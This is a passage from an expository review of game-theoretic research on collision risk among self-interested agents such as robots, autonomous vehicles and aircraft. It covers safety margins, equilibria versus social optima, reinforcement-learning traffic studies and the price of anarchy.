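Each agent must also be able to see how careful the other has been, and crashes alone are poor evidence of this. The chance of a crash is 2% when both are careful and 4% when one cheats, so an agent that cheats still avoids a crash in 96% of meetings. An agent that punished every crash would often punish another that had been careful.

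In *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009) used laboratory experiments to compare an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with games of *interdependent security*, in which one player's lack of protection can undo the other's protection. Players could learn their counterpart's choices in some of these games but not in others. The working paper on the experiments, *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, reports that randomness in the losses affected how much people invested in protection, but that the ability to learn the counterpart's choices had a larger effect.

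Most road users never knowingly meet again, so a careless driver's victims can't retaliate. In theory, the wider community can retaliate for them. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) gives an example in which people who keep changing partners sustain cooperation even though each knows only their own experience. Cooperation can last if anyone who is cheated stops cooperating with everyone, because the damage then spreads and eventually reaches the cheat. The paper also proves a much more general result for communities in which everyone carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with their conduct.

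*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that cooperation without labels is fragile. When some players never cooperate, and their number is uncertain in a suitably smooth way, cooperation among anonymous players becomes impossible in large groups. Even if players can recognise one another, cooperation fails when the group is too large for their patience. Specifically, it fails as (1 − *δ*)√*N* grows without limit, where *δ* now stands for the weight players give to the next round relative to this one, and *N* is the size of the group. If the group becomes a hundred times larger, 1 − *δ* must fall by a factor of ten to keep that quantity constant. Two companies whose robots share a corridor every day can therefore reasonably hope for reciprocity, but strangers on a motorway have little reason to expect it.

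### The claim that survives

One version of the claim holds even when agents differ and their losses are unequal. Suppose agents meet once, weigh risk against other costs, and can adjust their care by small amounts. At an equilibrium, if any agent is taking some care and could take more, and its care protects others without burdening them in other ways, then a little more care from that agent would lower social cost.

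This holds even for agent 2 in the second exception, which already takes more care than it would at the optimum. Raising its care by another 0.1 would cost it 0.20 and save it only 0.19, so it has no reason to do so. But the increase would also save agent 1 about 0.08, so the two together would gain.

That claim concerns small changes from the agents' current choices and does not imply that the optimum is safer overall. A stronger claim is that the equilibrium is never safer than the optimum. This holds for the equilibrium with the lowest potential if a crash costs every party the same and each agent's other costs depend only on its own choice.

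## What happens when simulated agents plan their own paths?

Simulated agents that plan their own paths tend to arrive sooner and leave less room for one another than they would under a joint plan. Li and Vorobeychik provide the most direct evidence. Their model nearly meets the conditions just given for an equilibrium that is never safer than the optimum. The agents choose whole paths through open space, so taking care means detouring or arriving later.

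### How the agents move

Time passes in steps. At each step an agent chooses a velocity, and its position changes according to

*r*(*t* + 1) = *A r*(*t*) + *B u*(*t*) + *ω*

Here *r* is the agent's position, *u* is its velocity and *ω* is a random disturbance drawn from a normal distribution. The matrices *A* and *B* describe how the agent responds to its controls. In the simulations both are the identity matrix, so the new position is the sum of the old position, the velocity and the disturbance.

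The disturbances have a covariance of 1.9*I*, which means a variance of 1.9 on each axis and no correlation between the axes. They add up as the agent travels, so after four steps the variance of its position is 7.6 on each axis. The chance of a collision depends on the two agents' relative position, which has a variance of 15.2 on each axis because both agents drift. That is a standard deviation of 3.9 units, about a quarter of an agent's width.

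Each agent minimises

*J* = *λT* + (1 − *λ*)*G*

where *T* is the number of steps it needs to reach its goal and *G* measures danger, with lower values being safer. The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1. A low *λ* means that the agent cares more about safety and less about time.

### From a chance of collision to a safety margin

The chance of colliding at some point on a trip is hard to calculate exactly, because an agent that has drifted off course at one step is likely to be off course at the next. Li and Vorobeychik therefore use the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If two agents have a 1% chance of overlapping at each of three steps, their chance of colliding is at most 3%, however the steps are related. The planning software can then keep the total risk low by allowing only a small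 risk, *g*, of colliding with each other agent at each step.

The next task is to turn each *g* into a distance. The agents are squares with sides of 15 units, so two of them overlap when their centres are less than 15 apart on both axes. That is the same as saying that one agent, shrunk to a point, has entered a square of side 30 around the other's centre. To stay out, the point only has to be beyond one edge of that square. Because of the noise, its planned position must be beyond the edge by at least

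√2 × *σ* × erf⁻¹(1 − 2*g*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the relative position. The function erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, and it converts a probability under the normal curve into a distance measured in standard deviations. Li and Vorobeychik call the result the *safety margin*.

At the fourth step, when *σ* is 3.9, a margin of 5.0 units limits the chance of an overlap to 10%. A margin of 9.1 units limits it to 1%, and 12.0 units to 0.1%. The first 5.0 units cut the risk from 50% to 10%, while the last 2.9 cut it by less than one percentage point.

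The agents minimise a substitute for the sum of these risks, which Li and Vorobeychik call *G*. It is minus the sum of *s* over all steps and all other agents, where *s* = erf⁻¹(1 − 2*g*) is the margin scaled by the uncertainty. Li and Vorobeychik cap *s* so that an agent cannot improve its score without limit by moving further away.

### Computing the equilibrium and the optimum

To find an agent's best response, Li and Vorobeychik hold the other agents' plans fixed and treat those agents as moving obstacles. An optimisation programme searches for the velocities that give the agent the lowest *J*. A yes-or-no variable for each step records whether the agent's expected position has reached the goal. At every step before it arrives, the agent's planned position must be outside at least one side of each obstacle by at least the safety margin. Once it arrives, the agent is removed from the problem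 and can no longer collide with anyone.

The simulated agents reach an equilibrium through *best-response dynamics*, in which one agent at a time replans against the others' latest plans until none can do better by replanning. The process stopped in every experiment, as expected from the potential-game argument.

The optimum comes from a joint programme that sets all the agents' velocities at once to minimise the sum of their objectives. The movement, speed limits and safety margins are the same as before, so the comparison isolates the effect of counting everyone's costs in each agent's plan, instead of only that agent's.

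Li and Vorobeychik ran every case with and without feedback. Without feedback, the agent follows the velocities it chose in advance, however far it drifts. With feedback, the agent compares its actual position with the planned one and adjusts its velocity by a fraction of the difference. They set this fraction, called the gain, at 0.5. If the adjustment removes half the error at each step, the 1% safety margin at the fourth step falls from 9.1 units to 5.2.

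The printed formula has the wrong sign for this. With a gain of 0.5, it adds half the error to the velocity, so the error would grow by half at each step. This may be only a mistake in the notation, but if the simulations used the formula as printed, the runs with feedback had more noise than the runs without it.

### Four encounters

Li and Vorobeychik simulated four encounters in a plane, with a top speed of 10 units per step on each axis.

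| Encounter | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | (10, 50) to (95, 50) | (90, 50) to (5, 10) | |
| Parallel | (10, 70) to (95, 70) | (10, 35) to (95, 35) | |
| Two-agent crossing | (10, 50) to (90, 50) | (50, 10) to (50, 90) | |
| Three-agent crossing | (50, 90) to (50, 5) | (85, 30) to (11, 73) | (14, 29) to (90, 73) |

(The second agent's goal in the head-on case is probably a misprint for (5, 50), because Li and Vorobeychik describe each goal as lying behind the other agent's starting point.)

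In the two-agent crossing, both agents would reach the centre at the fourth step if they went straight at full speed. The speed limit applies to each axis separately, so an agent can swerve sideways to avoid the other without slowing its progress towards the goal. Only a larger detour or a wait adds steps to the trip.

The equilibrium and the optimum had nearly the same average objective, but in equilibrium the agents arrived sooner and had worse safety scores. The difference was greatest in the head-on and parallel encounters. Feedback usually brought the equilibrium closer to the optimum, especially in safety, but it widened the gap in the crossings at high values of *λ*.

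In Li and Vorobeychik's model, feedback corrects an agent's drift from its own plan. Unlike a driver, the agent does not react when the other one strays, although Li and Vorobeychik suggest that feedback helps because agents that observe the state can adjust to avoid collisions.

### Why the agents give up safety for time

When two agents meet, the distance between them is the same for both, so they share one safety term. As with the shared crash loss earlier, the sum of their objectives counts it twice:

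*λ*(*T*₁ + *T*₂) + 2(1 − *λ*)*G*

The potential counts it only once:

*λ*(*T*₁ + *T*₂) + (1 − *λ*)*G*

At *λ* = 1/2, the potential weights time and safety equally, but the sum gives safety twice the weight of time. The joint plan is therefore the one that would minimise the potential at *λ* = 1/3. In general, the optimum for a given *λ* matches the lowest-potential equilibrium for *λ*/(2 − *λ*). The same holds with three agents, because each pair's separation still appears in exactly two agents' objectives.

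A small example shows how the totals can be so close while safety differs. Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and one agent could lower the shared *G* by 1 by taking one more step. The step would add 0.6 to that agent's objective for time and subtract only 0.4 for safety, so the agent doesn't take it. The step would also have subtracted 0.4 from the other agent's objective. Skipping it therefore leaves the combined objective only 0.2 higher than it could have been, because the saved time offsets most of the lost safety, even though the safety term is a full unit worse for each agent. For a related model of traffic, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* that if each pair of vehicles weighs its interaction equally, the equilibrium that minimises the potential has a total loss at most twice the optimum.

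Self-interest therefore leaves the agents only slightly worse off, by their own standard, in these encounters. The result matters more to anyone who values safety more than the agents do, such as a regulator or a bystander.

The same example helps with a discrepancy in the paper. Li and Vorobeychik write in their introduction that the safety gap opens up as safety becomes more important to the agents. In their results, they report that in the crossings the gap tends to be larger at relatively high values of *λ*, which is where safety matters less. Both patterns are possible, because the agent and the group disagree about an extra step only over a limited range of *λ*, and that range depends on how much safety the step buys:

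| Fall in *G* from one more step | The agent takes the step on its own if *λ* is below | The step is best for both agents if *λ* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The gap appears at low values of *λ* where a delay adds little safety, and at high values where it adds a lot. The crossings may be of the second kind, since a short wait there can take an agent out of the other's way altogether. The gap also cannot keep growing as safety becomes more important, because if *λ* were zero, the agents would care only about *G*, and the potential and the combined objective would rank all plans in the same order.

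### What the safety scores measure

Li and Vorobeychik conclude that equilibria have significantly more collisions than the agents would want. However, they plotted *G* instead of counting collisions, and *G* can get worse without the chance of a crash going up.

They justify *G* by pointing out that *s* always rises as the risk *g* falls. This holds for a single step but not for a sum over steps. Suppose one plan has *s* equal to 0 at one step and 2 at the next, while another has 0.9 at both. The first plan has the better *G* because its total is 2.0 and the second's is 1.8. But the first plan's risk is 50% at one step and 0.2% at the next, which gives a bound of about 50%. The second plan's risk is 10% at each step, which gives a bound of about 20%. An agent that minimises *G* would choose the first plan despite its much higher bound, because a very wide margin at one step can offset having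 no margin at another.

The parallel encounter has a different weakness. The two paths are 35 units apart, which leaves 20 units clear between the squares. If both agents went straight at full speed without feedback, noise would give them less than a 0.1% chance of colliding. Li and Vorobeychik found one of their most dramatic safety gaps here, but the gap is probably between two very small risks. The head-on encounter and the crossings are better evidence because the agents are in each other's way.

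Li and Vorobeychik present their results only as plots, so a reader cannot work out the differences in percentage points. All the agents in a run share the same *λ*, which leaves out encounters between a hurried agent and a patient one. No encounter has more than three agents, so the simulations don't show whether the gap grows or shrinks in dense traffic.

If an encounter has several equilibria, best-response dynamics stops at the first one it reaches, and the paper gives no results for different starting plans. Its findings closely fit the theory of crash externalities, but they are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

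### Counting collisions in simulated traffic

A more informative experiment would keep the vehicles, road and planning method the same, vary only how much weight each vehicle gives to the others' losses, and count the crashes. Researchers have since compared selfish and cooperative vehicles in larger simulations, many of which use *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

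Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the largest difference in collision rates. In *COIN*, they trained simulated cars to drive through an intersection without signals, a roundabout, and a road that narrows from four lanes to one. They trained each method eight times from different random starting points and tested it in 160 episodes per road layout. The collision rate is the percentage of vehicles that collided with another vehicle.

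| Method | What each vehicle learns to improve | Intersection | Roundabout | Narrowing road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITD3 | Its own reward | 21.8 | 12.1 | 6.6 |
| COIN | Its own reward plus the average reward of all vehicles | 3.9 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| IPPO | Its own reward | 18.0 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| CoPO | A mix of its own and its neighbours' rewards | 16.4 | 11.8 | 10.6 |

COIN, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, cut collisions at the intersection by 82% compared with ITD3. Both methods are built on the same learning algorithm, but COIN has a different reward and an additional *critic*, the part of the training software that estimates how well an action will turn out. This additional critic models how the vehicles in each pair affect each other, and Zhang and colleagues credit it with part of the improvement.

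The shared reward is probably too weak to explain a fall of that size. With 30 vehicles on the road, the average reward gives each a weight of one-thirtieth, so a vehicle trained this way counts another's loss at only about 3% of its own. In the two-agent model from the earlier sections, a weight that small would hardly change how much care an agent takes. A crash that blocks the road for everyone would count for more, because the small weights add up, but the vehicle would still mostly ignore the harm to the one it hit.

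The results for travel time were also mixed. At the intersection, the successful vehicles took 469 steps on average under ITD3 and 510 under COIN, which fits the idea that selfish agents trade safety for speed. On the other two roads, the COIN vehicles were both safer and faster. Crashed vehicles may have held up the selfish ones there, or the selfish ones may not have learned to drive as well.

IPPO and CoPO are a closer match, because CoPO belongs to the same family of learning methods and mainly adds concern for nearby vehicles. CoPO had a slightly lower collision rate than IPPO at the intersection and on the narrowing road, and a slightly higher one at the roundabout. These differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, which had a standard deviation of four to eight percentage points. CoPO also adjusts the weight each vehicle gives to its neighbours' losses during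 training, and it need not end up giving them full weight.

A social reward can also help vehicles learn without changing what they would do in equilibrium. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) gives an example from route choice, where the outcome is travel time, not collisions. Adding a reward based on the delay each vehicle causes others left the equilibria unchanged, but the vehicles approached the best outcome faster, and individual vehicles did better too. So if vehicles collide less after training with shared rewards, the reason may be that they learned more successfully, not that they started taking other vehicles' losses into account.

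*Trust-MARL* (2025) raises the same difficulty for vehicles merging onto a motorway. When every vehicle was automated, the collision rate was 4% for learners that did not cooperate and 2.5% for a cooperative method based on trust. *Trust-MARL* attributes the higher rate to the non-cooperative vehicles' behaviour, which kept oscillating in dense traffic. Vehicles that keep changing their behaviour have not reached an equilibrium, so the extra collisions need not result from an externality.

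*Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Lu, Tian and Lin, 2025) also reports fewer collisions than in two standard kinds of driving game. The vehicles adapt by imitating past choices that worked or trying new ones, and their reward includes a cooperation term, which is a penalty drawn at random from the range of past collision counts. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on how a vehicle's current choice affects the others, and the comparison doesn't test what would happen if it did.

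### A closer comparison, with few crashes to prevent

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Li and Vorobeychik's comparison. It models drivers using recordings of four intersections in Washington, D.C. Each simulated driver incurs penalties for straying from a preferred speed, leaving the lane, braking or steering hard, and coming too close to another car. In the self-interested version, each driver minimises its own total penalty, given what the others do, while in the cooperative version the drivers minimise the sum of all their penalties. Both versions use the same kinds of penalties and the same solution method, but Khakpour and colleagues fitted the weights to the recordings separately for each.

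They tested both versions on 90 pairs of vehicles not used for fitting, and counted how often the centres of two cars came within two metres. When the model was given where each car would end up, this happened once in the self-interested version and never in the cooperative one. When the model was given only the cars' routes, it happened in neither version. One close approach is too few to support a conclusion. The recorded drivers had rarely come near one another, so there was little danger for either version to avoid.

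The self-interested version predicted real drivers better. Given only the route, it had an average position error of 7.45 metres, compared with 7.77 for the cooperative version, and its advantage was larger for cars with another car nearby. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that these drivers anticipate one another while pursuing their own objectives. This supports using equilibrium models for traffic, but it doesn't show that such driving leads to more crashes.

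To create more dangerous encounters, they took 12 recorded pairs of cars and shifted one car of each pair in time, so that both would arrive within two seconds of each other at the point where their paths meet. They ran all 93 resulting encounters with the self-interested version, then varied the weight that both drivers placed on avoiding a predicted conflict.

| Weight on avoiding conflict | Encounters that ended in a collision |
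|---|---|
| 10 | 48% |
| 31.6 | 47% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 316 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 12% |

These figures roughly indicate how much the externality could matter. If both cars give the conflict term the same weight, it adds the same amount to each car's cost, so drivers who minimised their combined cost would count it twice, which is like doubling the weight. At a weight of 10, doubling would make almost no difference, since even tripling it lowers the collision rate by only one percentage point. At 100, doubling would lower the rate to between 43% and 28%. The comparison is approximate because the cars also have a separate cost for touching each other, which the table keeps fixed.

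That separate cost accounts for the 12% of encounters that still ended in a collision at the highest weight. Khakpour and colleagues had capped it, so when two cars were almost touching, a driver could incur a lower cost by accepting the contact than by braking. They replaced it with a much steeper cost that follows the cars' rectangular outlines, and reduced the cars' preference for sharp turns. None of the 93 encounters then ended in a collision, and no cars got stuck waiting for each other, although every driver was still minimising only its own cost.

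## How large is the loss from self-interest?

The usual measure of this loss is the *price of anarchy*, the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by that of the social optimum. A value of 1 means that self-interest causes no loss. In the two-agent example, the social cost is 14 at the equilibrium and 12 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 14/12, or about 1.17. By their own standard, the agents are 17% worse off at the equilibrium than at the optimum, but they crash three times as often (6% against 2%).

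The price of anarchy, a ratio of total costs, can be small even when the loss of safety is large, because agents who take too little care also spend less on it. In the example, expected crash losses are 12 in equilibrium and 4 at the optimum, a difference of 8. But agents spend only 2 on care in equilibrium, compared with 8 at the optimum, which saves them 6, so the price of anarchy reflects a net difference of only 2.

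A high price of anarchy does not necessarily mean more crashes either. The robots that settled on keeping left in the wider corridor never crashed, but their price of anarchy was 1.5 because their combined loss was 3 and the optimum was 2.

### What the ratio leaves in

The price of anarchy also depends on costs that nobody can avoid. Suppose each agent in the two-agent example also spends 20 on fuel per trip. The agents behave as before and crash just as often, but the equilibrium now costs 54 and the optimum 52, so the ratio falls to 1.04.

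In *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) describe travellers who must all use the same access road before choosing between two routes. A longer access road brings the ratio closer to 1 without changing anyone's choice of route. They propose comparing savings instead of costs, where an agent's saving is the gap between its cost and the cost at which it would give up the trip. If each agent in the example would give up at a cost of 10 (or 30 with the fuel), the two together save 8 at the optimum and 6 in equilibrium. The ratio is then 1.33 with or without the fuel. However, someone has to estimate the cost at which each agent would give up, and a higher estimate again brings the ratio closer to 1.

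### Driving as a congestion game

Researchers can rarely find every equilibrium of a realistic driving problem, so Zanardi and colleagues looked for an upper limit on the price of anarchy that holds for all of them. They treat driving as a *congestion game*, in which each player picks a set of resources and each resource gets worse for its users as more players pick it.

Each resource is a small square of road at one time step. A car's path determines which squares it covers at each step. If two cars cover the same square at the same step, both incur a larger penalty.

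With only these resources, a near miss would carry no greater penalty than passing far apart. Zanardi and colleagues therefore add copies of the grid for different levels of proximity. A car covers roughly its own body on the first level and a larger circle on each further level. In one example the radii are 1.5, 3.5 and 6 metres, so two cars whose centres are 5 metres apart overlap on the second and third levels but not on the first. Cars share more squares as they get closer, and the designer can set the highest penalty on the first level.

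The cost of a square is a polynomial in the number of cars using it, with no negative coefficients. Its highest power, *d*, controls how sharply costs rise with crowding. If the cost is proportional to the number of cars, *d* is 1, and a car that shares a square with two others incurs three times the cost it would alone. If the cost is proportional to the number of cars squared, *d* is 2, and the car incurs nine times the cost. Zanardi and colleagues expect *d* to be small in practice, and note that common models of driving assume the total proximity cost is the sum of the costs from each neighbouring car.

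Cars also have the personal costs described earlier, such as discomfort from hard acceleration. The number α∗ is the largest for which every car's personal cost is at least α∗ times its proximity cost, in every equilibrium and every optimum. If α∗ is 1, for example, at least half of each car's total cost is personal.

Theorem 10 of the paper limits the price of anarchy in terms of *d* and α∗. Let *k* be the positive solution of

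(1 + α∗)*x*^(*d*+1) = (*x* + 1)^*d* + α∗

rounded down to a whole number, and let *A* stand for (*k* + 1)^(*d*+1) − *k*^(*d*+1). The price of anarchy is then at most

[(*k* + 1)^(2*d*+1) − *k*^(*d*+1)(*k* + 2)^*d* + α∗*A*] / [(1 + α∗)*A* − (*k* + 2)^*d* + (*k* + 1)^*d*]

When *d* is 1, *k* is always 1 and the formula shrinks to (5 + 3α∗)/(2 + 3α∗). That gives 2.5 when α∗ is 0 and 1.6 when α∗ is 1. The limit rises quickly with *d*:

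| Highest power *d* | Limit at α∗ = 0 | Limit at α∗ = 1 | Limit at α∗ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 3.33 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 10.5 | 2.48 |

### Where the limit comes from

The proof relies on a property called *smoothness*, which limits the total cost agents would incur if each switched alone to its part of the optimum. *C*(*e*) is the social cost of an equilibrium *e*, and *C*(*o*) is that of the optimum *o*. If one car switches from its equilibrium path to its path in the optimum while the others stay put, its cost cannot fall, because *e* is an equilibrium. This holds for every car, so *C*(*e*) is no greater than the sum of the cars' costs after these separate switches.

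Suppose that *x* cars use a square in equilibrium and *y* cars use it at the optimum. A car that switches alone finds at most *x* + 1 cars there, including itself. If the cost to each car equals the number of cars, the *y* cars that would switch to this square would pay at most *y*(*x* + 1) in total. For all whole numbers,

*y*(*x* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*x*²

The square costs *y*² in total at the optimum, because *y* cars pay *y* each, and likewise *x*² in equilibrium. Adding up all the squares gives

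*C*(*e*) ≤ (5/3)*C*(*o*) + (1/3)*C*(*e*)

so *C*(*e*) is at most 2.5 times *C*(*o*). (Zanardi and colleagues swap the equilibrium and the optimum when they state which outcomes the condition must cover. The slip doesn't affect the limit, because α∗ applies to both.)

Personal costs lower the limit because they involve no externality. If a car switches to the path it takes in the optimum, its personal cost is the same as in the optimum, whatever the other cars do. The larger the share of personal costs in the total, the less self-interest can raise the total. When α∗ is 1, the limit becomes (5/3 + 1)/(2/3 + 1) = 1.6.

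But drivers can't change some of their personal costs. For example, the fuel that every trip uses also raises α∗ and so lowers the limit, although it doesn't make anyone drive more safely.

The proximity costs contain a similar fixed amount. A car incurs a cost for the squares it covers even when it is alone, since it counts as one of the cars using them. Two cars in exactly the same place each incur at most 2^*d* times the proximity cost of a car on an empty road, which is at most twice the cost if *d* is 1. A head-on collision may well be far worse than that, and Zanardi and colleagues assume that neither the equilibria nor the optima contain collisions. Their theorem is therefore mainly about how closely cars pass.

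Removing the charge for driving alone would not change anyone's choice, because a car covers the same number of squares wherever it is. But the proof would no longer work, because the cost of a square would become *x* − 1, which has a negative coefficient. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) shows that overlap costs and private preferences don't by themselves guarantee a finite limit on the price of anarchy. In its counterexample, the optimum costs 4ε and an equilibrium costs 3 + 4ε, for any ε > 0. The ratio is 76 at ε = 0.01 and 751 at ε = 0.001, but the equilibrium costs 3 more than the optimum in both cases. The paper also checks every outcome of 92 small planning games. In the 88 where the optimum had a positive cost, the highest price of anarchy was 5, in a game with four travellers where the worst equilibrium cost 10 and the optimum cost 2.

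### What trained cars do

Zanardi and colleagues also estimated the price of anarchy in SMARTS, a traffic simulator for reinforcement learning. They used an intersection and a merge, each with two to four cars. At every step a car could keep its lane, slow down, or change lanes to the left or right. Its score fell with time, hard acceleration and closeness to other cars. It also received a one-time penalty for crashing or leaving the road and a one-time reward for reaching its destination.

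To approximate the optimum, they trained a single policy that controlled all the cars. To find equilibria, they trained a separate policy for each car, repeated the training several times, and kept the run with the worst total. They then averaged the costs over 200 simulated encounters.

| Scenario | Cars | Training runs that settled down | Observed price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 2 | 8 | 1.28 |
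| Intersection | 3 | 6 | 1.22 |
| Intersection | 4 | 5 | 1.18 |
| Merge | 2 | 10 | 1.41 |
| Merge | 3 | 10 | 1.16 |
| Merge | 4 | 7 | 1.27 |

Zanardi and colleagues conclude that self-interested cars can do well without central control. The ratios are all below 1.5 and don't rise steadily with the number of cars, but four cars is still very light traffic.

They acknowledge that the true ratios are probably higher, because five to ten training runs can't find every equilibrium. The number of combined actions also grows exponentially with the number of cars, so the joint policy may have missed the true optimum, which would make the observed ratios too low as well. But if the cars had not fully learned to drive, the loss from self-interest would look larger than it is.

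The results don't separate crashes from the other costs. A ratio of 1.28 could mean that the cars crashed more often, passed too close to one another, or took longer. If the totals include the reward for arriving, this raises the ratio, because the reward lowers the cost of every successful trip by a fixed amount.

The theorem also differs from the experiments in that its cars commit to their whole trajectories at the start, while the trained cars react to what they see. Reacting lets a car brake when another strays, but it also lets a car push in because it expects the other to brake, and the theorem doesn't limit the damage from that. Probine, Low and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, also note that these limits on the loss depend on trajectories fixed in advance and apply only to restricted classes of congestion games.

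Some of the loss in the experiments probably comes from poor coordination. The cars learned to cross the intersection in different orders in different training runs, which Zanardi and colleagues call different "driving cultures". Some of these orders were less efficient than others, for example when the cars kept left.

Probine and colleagues give an example in which poor coordination accounts for the whole loss. Two robots on a line each try to minimise the same total, the effort of moving plus a penalty for being close together. If both stay where they are, the total is 1.0. Neither can lower it by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium. If both move apart, the total falls to 0.886. The price of anarchy is therefore about 1.13, although each robot already counts every cost to the other. Moving apart cuts the proximity penalty by 44%, from 1.0 to about 0.56, but lowers the total by only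 11%.

### Collision risk as congestion

A congestion game can also use the chance of a conflict in place of a penalty for closeness. Li, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Collision Risk in Multi-Agent Path Planning*, did this for air traffic. They divide the sky into waypoints and flight levels, and an aircraft is at risk if another is in the same place during the same short interval. If *x*ⱼ is the chance that aircraft *j* is there, the risk to aircraft *i* is

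1 − ∏(1 − *x*ⱼ)

where the product covers all the other aircraft. Two others with a 10% chance each would therefore create a risk of 19%. Each aircraft minimises the cost of departing from its flight plan or arriving late, plus a constant *k* times its own risk. With a low *k* the aircraft hardly avoids others, and with a high *k* it accepts long detours to do so.

Li and colleagues applied this to 75 flights that left the two main Paris airports during part of 3 July 2017. They assumed that an aircraft reached its intended point 95% of the time and a neighbouring one otherwise. The highest risk was 94% under the original flight plans. When the aircraft took account of their own risk, the highest risk fell to about 3% within ten rounds of the calculation. The objective that the calculation minimised fell much less, from 2,200 to 1,900.

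These risks are the chances that aircraft share a region of airspace, which controllers would normally prevent, not that they physically collide. The comparison also uses flight plans that ignored the uncertainty in the other aircraft's positions as its baseline, so it doesn't give a price of anarchy. But it shows that self-interested agents can remove most of a risk when they give up little to avoid it.

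The form of the game also limits the loss from self-interest in one of its equilibria. Apart from a constant, the potential counts every aircraft in a region beyond the first, while social cost counts all of them whenever there are at least two. Two aircraft in the same region therefore add one to the potential and two to social cost, while three add two to the potential and three to social cost. Social cost is never more than double the potential, so the equilibrium with the lowest potential has at most twice the optimal social cost. However, the calculation by Li and colleagues finds only local solutions, so it may not reach that equilibrium.

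### A ratio without limit

In some traffic problems, the loss from self-interest has no upper limit. Iwase, Stein and colleagues (2022) prove this in *A Polynomial-time Decentralised Algorithm for Coordinated Management of Multiple Intersections* for cars that book time slots at a series of intersections. Each car has a fixed route and speed and tries to minimise its own wait.

In one example, only one car can cross an intersection at a time, every stretch of road takes five time steps to drive, and no car may wait more than one step at an intersection. Cars 1 and 2 reach the same intersection together. If car 1 waits one step, everyone else gets through without stopping, and the total delay is one step. If car 2 waits instead, it reaches its next intersection at the same time as car 3. Car 3 then has to wait, which puts it in the way of car 4, so car 4 has to wait too, for a total delay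 of three steps.

The second outcome is an equilibrium. Only car 1 could prevent the delays, and it would have to wait a step for the benefit of others. Each further car that follows car 4 adds another step of delay. With *N* cars the equilibrium costs *N* − 1 steps and the optimum costs 1, so the ratio is 9 for ten cars and 99 for a hundred. (Iwase and colleagues add a small constant to both totals, because in some cases the best total delay is zero.)

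None of these cars can crash, because the rules forbid two cars with crossing paths from using the same slot, so the example concerns an externality of delay. The ratio is also so high because it leaves out the time the cars spend moving. If each trip took 15 steps without waiting, a hundred cars would take 1,599 steps in the equilibrium and 1,501 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.07. The equilibrium has 98 more steps of delay than the optimum in both calculations.

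The usual outcome was also much better than the worst. Iwase and colleagues simulated 24 intersections using traffic data from Athens. With 20 cars, each choosing its own slots along its whole route, the better version of their method produced a total delay 2.6% above the optimum on average. That average excludes cases without any conflict, which would have lowered it further. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives a simple game with a similar gap between the worst case and the average. Its worst equilibrium is twice as bad as the optimum, but agents that start from a random point and gradually adjust reach the optimum about 74% of the time, and their outcome is on average 1.26 times as bad as the optimum.

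Crashes can also make the ratio arbitrarily large if there is no limit to how many agents one crash can harm. Suppose a crash would harm *n* agents equally, and one of them could prevent it at a cost just above its own expected loss. That agent won't take the precaution if it is self-interested, so the group's total expected loss is almost *n* times what the precaution would have cost. For a 50-car pile-up, the ratio could be close to 50.

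This is also the worst case for the equilibrium with the lowest potential when everyone's losses are equal, because social cost is then at most *n* times the potential. For crashes between two cars, the limit is 2, as in Hu and colleagues' result in the last section.

In their analysis, the limit for a pair becomes 1 + *r* if one car gives the interaction *r* times as much weight as the other. A threefold difference, for example, gives a limit of 4. The lorry driver at the narrow bridge had nothing to lose, so there is no limit for that pair. Hu and colleagues suggest that designers of automated vehicles could guard against large losses by avoiding big differences in these weights.

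### Nearly efficient and much less safe

The evidence suggests that selfish driving is nearly efficient overall but much less safe than it should be. The observed ratios are mostly between 1.1 and 1.4, yet a ratio of 1.17 can go with three times as many crashes. Li and Vorobeychik's simulated planners likewise had almost the same average objective as a joint plan but worse safety scores.

Both can be true because social cost changes very little near the optimum, while the chance of a crash changes steadily. The table shows this in the two-agent example as both agents reduce their care from the optimal level.

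| Care taken by each agent | Chance of a crash | Social cost | Social cost divided by the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (optimum) | 2% | 12 | 1 |
| 0.035 | 3% | 12.125 | 1.01 |
| 0.03 | 4% | 12.5 | 1.04 |
| 0.02 (equilibrium) | 6% | 14 | 1.17 |

Taking slightly less care than the optimum barely changes the agents' total cost, because what they save on care almost offsets what they lose in extra crashes. Each further reduction in care adds slightly more to the total, so doubling the shortfall doubles the number of extra crashes but quadruples the extra cost. A small shortfall can therefore cause 50% more crashes while raising the total cost by only 1%.

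The price of anarchy can be low even when all the crash risk at equilibrium is due to self-interest. If the chance of a crash without any care were 8% instead of 10%, the optimum would have no crashes and the equilibrium would have a 4% chance of one, but the price of anarchy would be only 1.25.

People also disagree about what counts as a small ratio. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) discusses the limit of 4/3 on this ratio when drivers choose their own routes and delay rises in proportion to traffic. The researchers who proved the limit saw it as good news, because it showed that selfish choices could do only limited harm. A city's traffic planner might be less pleased, because travel could still take a third longer than necessary.

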